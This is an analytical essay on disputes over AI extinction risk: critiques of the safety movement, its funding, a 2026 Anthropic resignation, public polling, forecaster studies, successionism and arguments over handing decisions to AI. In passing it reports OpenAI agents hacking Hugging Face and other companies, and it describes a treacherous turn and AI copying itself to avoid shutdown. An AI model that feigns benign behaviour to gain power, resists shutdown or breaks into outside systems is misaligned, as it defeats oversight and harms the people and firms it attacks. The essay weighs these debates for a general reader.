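Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. In 2024, she and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued that seven overlapping ideologies motivate the race to build human-level AI. They call the bundle TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace it to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In their account, believers hope superintelligence will create a paradise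 and fear it will cause an apocalypse, and both feelings drive them to build it first.

Some of this history is accurate. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading eugenicist. In 1996 Nick Bostrom wrote a racist message to the Extropians mailing list, and he apologised for it in 2023. His 2002 list of existential risks included the possibility that less talented people would have more children, though he thought it unlikely to matter.

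Gebru and Torres are also right that fear can lead people to build AI. Legg, Altman and the founders of Anthropic all gave the danger as a reason to start a laboratory or to build AI before someone worse did. Their thesis explains the origin of the fear less well. Norbert Wiener, who was not a transhumanist, warned about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, and Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed by comparing computers with brains. The bundle also groups Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, with Yudkowsky, who wants to stop anyone from building it.

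Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a narrower argument that is easier to defend. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group of people who share methods, assumptions and funders and who decide among themselves what counts as knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. A newcomer might learn about the risk on a forum, take a job that 80,000 Hours recommends and then write a paper for readers who learned about it the same way. Each step is reasonable, but nobody involved has much reason to ask whether a different harm deserves the attention instead.

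In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tested a related complaint on 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

The contrast partly results from the method. A language model sorted the papers, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A paper about racial bias in software would therefore usually count as ethics. But safety research has indeed grown, and few engineers who study how to control a model also study whether it treats people unfairly.

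Many critics on the left think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Max Tegmark gave them an example when he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Funders and governments might still be more easily distracted than the public, since they have to divide a fixed budget.

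### Fear as advertising

Other critics blame the companies. A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It may also hope for regulation that would burden smaller competitors more. A law that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion and all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy".

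The theory doesn't require anyone to be lying. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from them. Similarly, an AI company could profit from laws that sincere pessimists had asked for, and its executives might find it convenient to agree with the pessimists.

The details of the charge don't fit Anthropic well, though. The California law it endorsed in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but not start-ups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* adds that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. Several leaders also described the danger before they had anything to sell. Altman, for instance, published his essays months before OpenAI existed.

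The advertising theory does explain why the warnings have cost the companies so little. Two months after Amodei's remarks sent chip stocks down, investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. An executive who believes in the danger and one who only wants attention can say the same thing and both get rich, so an outsider can't tell them apart by their words. Giving up money is better evidence of what somebody believes.

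### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

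He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares in it vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. That counts against the advertising theory, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

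Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

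The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Ben Goertzel heads SingularityNET, an AI project that aims for human-level machines, and once directed research at Yudkowsky's institute. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry to change it from inside, then chose his timing with the help of an effective altruist network. He notes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that has reportedly received effective altruist grants. The next year, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Coxon a scholarship of $20,159, according to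 one group's reading of its filings. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip".

If the scholarship is real, Coxon had contact with the movement before he worked on large models, and he may well have got his worry from it. That would make him a clearer case of effective altruist influence than Altman or Hinton. But the foundation meant the scholarship for people who already cared about the long-term future, so he may have been worried before he received it. The worry seems heartfelt to Goertzel himself. He is also an odd person to cite in support of the TESCREAL thesis, since he wrote a manifesto for cosmism, one of the seven ideologies it groups together, and now attacks effective altruists, whose ideology is another of the seven, for spreading doom.

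Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, accepts part of Goertzel's account. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) notes that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert also suspects, without proof, that Coxon asked safety groups to spread the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI catastrophe, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal. He says nobody involved expected the posts to spread so far.

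Earlier resignations support Lambert's argument. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". His warning drew about one million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The same movement, with most of the same donors, could have promoted Sharma's warning, which came seven months before Coxon's. If it could produce 169 million views on demand, it would presumably have done so then.

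Between the two resignations, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and most Americans turned against data centres. Luck probably mattered too. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. If the first few people say a danger is real, later ones may sensibly defer to them, even when their own evidence weakly suggests otherwise. Everyone after that sees more people agreeing but learns almost nothing new from them. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

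### What the money bought

Effective altruists and their allies have paid for persuasion as well as research. They fund think tanks, fellowships in Congress and statements by scientists. The Future of Life Institute, which owes much of its wealth to a gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin, also funds Tarbell, the publisher of the AI news site Transformer. Transformer discloses this funding, which is relevant to judging its reporting.

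The loudest campaign groups are often the poorest. PauseAI, which organises protests, says it has received about $600,000 since it started in 2023. ControlAI, also founded in 2023, grew out of an AI start-up, not a charity for effective giving. It is more professional than PauseAI and once hired a blimp to fly over an AI safety summit, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

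The industry spends far more on elections. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped start Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Innovation Council Action, a group with Sacks's blessing, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Together, these sums are about ten times the $20 million Anthropic gave to the group backing candidates who favour safety laws.

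Effective altruists have also found that money doesn't reliably win votes. In 2022 a political group that Bankman-Fried funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon, but he lost his primary. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law, did better with individual donors, raising $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign for Congress, as Hashim reports in *The AI midterms have already begun*. A post on LessWrong urged readers to donate, and many commenters said they were giving the maximum of about $7,000.

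Total spending on AI safety is still larger than these election budgets, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Most of that pays for technical work that few voters will hear about. Sacks is right that the sum is enormous, but money spent on testing models does much less to frighten voters than the same amount spent on television ads.

### Public fear and the dates of the campaigns

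The polls don't fit well with the claim that paid advocacy caused the fear. If it did, the fear should have been rare before the money arrived and grown with the spending.

| Date | What the poll found | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 44% of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Monmouth University) | Open Philanthropy had barely begun to fund AI work |
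| January 2023 | 55% worried about the same thing (Monmouth University) | ChatGPT was two months old, and the year's open letters had not appeared |
| September 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (*Politico*) | OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and company leaders had warned of the danger |

*Politico* asked a different question, so its figure can't show how much the fear grew after 2023. But more than four in ten Americans were already worried in 2015, when few of them could have heard of effective altruism. They had seen films about murderous machines, and newspapers had quoted Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI.

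The Pew Research Center asks more broadly whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who are more concerned rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT and the open letters both fall in that period, so the poll can't separate their effects. By 2025 the share was 50%, although Coefficient Giving had more than doubled its yearly spending on AI safety since 2024.

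Sacks's comparison with China is weaker still. The polling firm Ipsos found that 39% of Americans in 2024 thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 35% in 2022. Americans had therefore become slightly friendlier to AI while the donors Sacks blames were spending heavily. Canadians, at 40%, and the Dutch, at 36%, were about as sceptical as Americans, and Moskovitz's grants in Washington are unlikely to explain Dutch scepticism.

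Much of the hostility is about electricity prices and people's economic prospects rather than extinction. Lichtenberg reports that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of Americans opposed building them rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said voters mainly asked whether AI would devastate their own or their children's economic future. Such worries gave Coxon a receptive audience, but effective altruists have spent very little on the issue of electricity prices.

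Advocacy probably had some effect. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and effective altruists helped produce such headlines in 2023. They also helped supply the argument that journalists repeat whenever an AI system misbehaves. So they may have made a vague unease more specific, but the polls can't show how many people would otherwise have feared only for their jobs.

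### The calls to slow down

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all called for slower AI development in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies. None of them depends on effective altruists for money, and Altman has openly criticised the movement. Their worries also date from 2015 or earlier. Without being paid, the three men reached a far larger audience than any think tank.

Their motives are harder to judge. A slowdown that covered everyone would protect the leading companies, and asking for one carries little risk when the president is certain to refuse. Altman has already gone back on one request for regulation. But talk of slowing down hurt technology shares, which would be surprising if the calls were meant as advertising. The calls are therefore weak evidence that the three men would slow down, but they make it very hard to argue that the fear exists only because effective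 altruists pay for it.

Trump's attacks may even have spread the fear. Nolan and Forlini observe that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the government began its campaign. A few weeks of polling can't show that the campaign caused this, but people who had never heard of effective altruism now know that the president is arguing with the heads of AI companies about whether robots will take over.

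### Where a fear comes from and whether it is true

Even if Sacks were right about all the effects of the money, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. Companies and charities have paid for accurate warnings about cigarettes as well as exaggerated ones about vaccines.

The number of people who share a belief is weaker evidence for it when they didn't reach it independently. If ten researchers separately conclude that AI could kill everyone, their agreement counts for a good deal, but it counts for much less if one of them persuaded the other nine and a single donor pays all ten. Weiss-Blatt and Ahmed are therefore right to ask who funds and trains the people who sound the alarm. Those who dismiss it deserve the same scrutiny, since Sacks is a technology investor and Trump wants the stock market to rise.

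Critics who discount the believers still have to answer their arguments and experiments, no matter who paid for the warnings. Lambert does so by arguing for "lossy self-improvement", in which he expects AI to speed up AI research by much less than the pessimists think. Models already beat people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but he finds them weak at intuition and creativity, and people still have to decide which projects get the computing power. If he is right, researchers will gain less and less from handing more of their work to AI.

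## The philosophical differences among pessimists and between them and their opponents

Researchers will eventually find out whether Lambert is right about self-improvement. Other disputes about AI could continue even if everyone had the same data, because people differ on how far to trust an argument that nobody can test and on what they would be willing to lose. Pessimists disagree on both questions, and some have more in common with their opponents than with other pessimists.

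### Near-certainty and even odds

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, every person on Earth will die. They mean this literally, but they don't claim to know when or how it will happen. They compare it to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the loss of control over superhuman AI as the book's one "easy call".

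They have two main reasons for this confidence. First, engineers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so they can't choose exactly what a system will want. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution favoured humans who had many children, yet humans went on to invent contraception. Second, engineers would have to get safety right the first time, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and a failure on a stronger one would leave nobody to correct it.

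The ice cube is a poor comparison, because physicists have a tested theory of heat and people have watched many ice cubes melt. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained mind will want. Evolution is a single example, and it had no equivalent of the engineers who can inspect a model partway through training and retrain it. These are good reasons to worry about superintelligence, but they don't justify near-certainty.

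Many people accept most of the argument but stop short of its conclusion. Mowshowitz, in his *Book review*, would put "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees. When Scott Alexander was choosing AI grants, he asked Yudkowsky's institute why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals, and it answered "moral clarity". Alexander admits in his own *Book review* that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Clarity is useful in a campaign, but it doesn't make a forecast more likely to be right. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

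Karnofsky has an equally low opinion of how people are handling AI. When 80,000 Hours asked him how far the world was from a rational response, he proposed a scale from 0 to 10 and put humanity "pretty close to a 0". He still thinks a good outcome is about as likely as not, even if people stay this reckless, and calls such an outcome "success without dignity". The phrase plays on Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, which announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke.

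In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, the first AIs to match people are unreliable but don't all seek power, so fairly simple safeguards are enough to get useful work out of them. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do 2.5 million years of research in three months. People could use that research to make the next, more dangerous generation safe.

He also gives a strong reason to doubt his own scenario. The best strategy for a hostile AI, he says, would be to do nothing hostile while people put it in charge of more and more, which is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky thus agree on most of the dangers, and disagree mainly about whether people will get useful warnings and help from AI before it is too late.

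### Sceptics who distrust the argument itself

Yann LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building it and fixing what fails. He also thinks people won't build a design that turns out to be dangerous. That is hard to reconcile with the industry's behavior, since Altman, Amodei and Musk have all called AI dangerous and kept building it. His comparison with jet engines is stronger, but it holds only if engineers survive each failure and can learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they would survive a failure with superintelligence.

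Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for debunking claims about AI, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, and an engineer can use physics to work out the risk of a bridge collapse. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases to count and no accepted theory to apply, so they can rely only on their own judgement. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, get in the way of governing AI well.

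Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't remove the need for an estimate, because a government that passes or rejects a costly safety law is acting as if the risk were high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments can choose policies that help whether the risk is high or low, such as making hospitals and power grids harder to attack. This is sensible advice for most dangers, but it wouldn't help much against a superintelligence that people had already failed to control.

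Their better argument, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that even powerful inventions take decades to change the world, because firms, workers and laws have to adapt. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made a similar observation in a lecture at Harvard. He said that someone who had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. For example, OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without any company having to reorganise first.

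### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether argument could bring the two sides together. It recruited 22 people, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 worried participants were all experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study.

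The participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
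| The same (at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or great misery within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

After eight weeks, the sceptical and worried groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 150, and many participants said the arguments hadn't caused what movement there was. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Both expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century. The sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to displace humanity, partly because the world usually changes slowly and killing every last person would be hard even for an advanced AI.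 The worried group reasoned from what humans did to mammoths and other large animals that a less intelligent species is in danger once a more intelligent one arrives.

They also disagreed about method. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. For example, Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, reasons from four premises, including that AI able to overpower humanity is possible by 2100 and that competition will lead someone to build it. The sceptics doubted that such arguments predict much and wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. One commenter on the results suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, since history favours the sceptics by default. Another thought that was probably right, but replied that an argument isn't good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with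 good forecasting records.

The best cruxes were surprisingly weak. One was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The probabilities people started with explain a lot of this. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who began at 20% should move to about 71%, but someone who began at 0.12% should move only to 1.2%. The discovery leaves them further apart in percentage points, although both have reasoned correctly.

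The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). Earlier that year, the institute had checked the forecasts from its larger 2022 tournament, and one result favoured the worried side. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on such questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the sceptics' mistake about mathematics doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

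### Building it before someone worse does

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gives two reasons for building superintelligence. The company expected it to lead to a much better world, and thought that trying to stop it would be risky and very difficult. Anthropic's founders also assumed that somebody would build powerful AI whatever they did. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the choice to build it by its consequences. He accepts that littering is wrong even when one more wrapper makes no difference, because everyone would be better off if all the people who reason alike stopped. But he thinks most of his competitors don't reason as he does and would carry on without him. He compares his situation to that of a person fighting off tigers in the wilderness, who isn't betraying any agreement with them.

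The strength of this argument depends on how much a careful builder can reduce the danger. Suppose a careless company would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe and a careful one 25%. Campaigning for a treaty instead has a one-in-ten chance of removing the danger altogether, so it lowers the risk only to 45%, and the worried engineer should build. Now suppose even careful companies almost always fail, and care lowers the risk only from 95% to 90%. The same campaign would lower it to 85.5%, so the engineer should refuse to build. Yudkowsky and Soares hold estimates close to the second set. They think it hardly matters who builds the machine, and they want a treaty that governments would enforce by destroying illegal data centres if they had to.

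Some people object to judging choices only by their consequences. In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job working on them. If George refuses, a more zealous man will take the job and the weapons will arrive sooner. Someone who looks only at consequences must tell George to accept. Williams didn't think the answer was obvious, because people are responsible for what they do in a way they aren't for what others do. Jacob Coxon put himself in roughly the position George would have been in if he had taken the job and then resigned.

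Consent is another issue. Drivers impose a small risk on pedestrians without asking each one, so a rule against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary life. But pedestrians gain from roads, and voters can change the speed limit. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and most of the people who would die have never had a vote on whether to take that risk. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, would require strong public support before anyone developed it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people should decide democratically on the limits for AI, but it kept building AI even though it said it didn't yet know how to design a way for them to do so.

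A defender can reply that consent matters less in an emergency, just as a passenger may take the wheel from a drunk bus driver without asking the other passengers. That would justify taking over a reckless AI company, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor, and OpenAI is still operating. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, but he joined Anthropic anyway. The reasons he gives in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* answer the argument from consequences much better than the one from consent.

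### Whether the survivors must be human

Nearly everyone in these disputes wants to avoid extinction, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Successionists would accept human extinction if AI took humanity's place. Some of them think greater intelligence should inherit the universe. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said that if humans were really holding the universe back, their extinction "would be OK". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and founder of the accelerationist movement, urges people to follow the "will of the universe".

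Michael Druggan, then an employee of Musk's company xAI, argued for a "worthy successor" to humanity and said people should accept their fate if it used their atoms to build data centres. According to *AI #161 Part 2*, he later said he would prefer humans to live alongside a superintelligence, but thought its value made extinction "a risk worth taking". Musk fired him, but has since called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one). In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) notes that this is ironic because Musk had ended his friendship with Larry Page over much the same idea.

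Kindness can also lead to this conclusion. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. If machines can be happier than people for the same amount of electricity, then using that electricity to run machines does more good. In a paper on digital minds, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that would give such machines 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%.

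Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacks this reasoning in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He calls the human share of the bargain a terrarium, but he worries more that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee even that. Suppose an AI-run future would contain a thousand times as much well-being as a human-run one. A total utilitarian should then prefer a 1% chance of the AI-run future to a certain human one, because the gamble has ten times the expected well-being, even if humanity would end whether it succeeded or failed.

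The logic is sound, but Hendrycks has little evidence that people who run AI companies think this way. He cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who guesses that 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. His evidence about particular leaders is mostly that the Amodeis and Amanda Askell have ties to effective altruists through marriage and shared housing, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. He also wants the government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once companies need fewer human researchers. That would presumably require officials to examine employees' moral philosophy, which should alarm people who aren't utilitarians too.

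Effective altruists replied to Hendrycks in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One said that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's happiness, so even a person who wanted blissful machines would have to solve alignment first. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, and it means that successionism gives no reason to race. Others said that a utilitarian can favour human survival and human control, and that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with extinction. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise also helps the utilitarians, because the machines would lose almost nothing by leaving humans 0.01% of resources.

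Hendrycks proposes a theory called Eigenism, in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. It easily explains why a mother may save her own child first. But a critic in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* points out that people may also feel closer to others of their own sex or race, and that a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism, but its conclusions are at least as uncomfortable as those of the view he wants to replace.

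Connor Williams makes a related humanist criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In his view, effective altruists have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let it and its machines inherit the future, so he wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. The charge of closeness is well founded, since Anthropic's employees may soon be among the movement's largest donors. Quillette had already urged effective altruists in 2023 to "rediscover humanism".

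Humanism is also ambiguous. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that many transhumanists who reject AI successors still want "posthumans", such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers, to replace the biological species. Whether people see this as survival or extinction depends on whether they think an uploaded person is still the same person or a copy.

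### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies began to argue about a milder version of succession, in which people survive but machines make the important decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Dario Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

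Rivals had already been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In a lecture, Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will run companies and governments. He said that people accept it because they think it is inevitable rather than good, and that he despised it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, states that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

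Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if an autocrat made decisions more efficiently. He then accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

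Amodei's distinction is valid, since a patient can let a machine operate on her without letting it decide who gets operations. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks. In one of them, a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. That is hard to classify as a task, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He raised it only as one possibility, and added that the AI's judgement might derive from human values.

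An AI can also end up governing by doing enough separate tasks, even if no one decides that it should. If it drafts the budget, predicts the effects and answers the minister's questions, the minister still signs but may no longer be able to object. Karnofsky's patient AI gains power this way. Altman's company automates such work as eagerly as Amodei's does. Amodei's complaint about slogans is therefore fair, but it doesn't address the worry.

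### The cost of delay

Accelerationists think that pessimists ignore people who are dying now. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Unlike Sutton and Verdon, who are willing to see humanity replaced, he wants AI to serve people, and he has dismissed the idea that it will develop goals of its own by comparing it to a toaster. *Can Humanity Survive AI* accuses the wider movement, "effective accelerationism", of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is good because it is natural. The criticism is fair when applied to Verdon's appeal to the will of the universe, but not to Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths.

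Some effective altruists share part of this view. Matthew Barnett disagrees with most of the movement about slowing AI, but still considers himself a member because he wants to use evidence to do the most good. In *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform*, he complains that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value, although the case for it depends on uncertain facts. Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* alarmed many of the industry's leaders, argued in a 2026 paper that for people alive today, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, because they will all eventually die without it. He favours moving quickly until the technology is close and then pausing briefly.

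The comparison of building superintelligence to risky surgery suits an old patient better than a healthy child, who could wait thirty years for a safer operation. A patient also agrees to surgery, whereas one company would be risking the lives of eight billion people who haven't agreed. Much of the benefit may not require superintelligence, since companies could use narrower systems to design drugs while holding back the ones that might take over. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks how people can get the most from technology while supplying enough safety, which is a more useful question than whether to be for or against it.

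Even on Andreessen's terms, the case for speed depends on how large the danger is. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of everyone alive. The delay would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The median sceptic in the forecasters' study put the risk at 0.12%, so on these figures a year's delay could not be justified. The median worried participant put it at 20%, in which case the delay would be justified if a year of safety work removed more than about a fiftieth of the risk.
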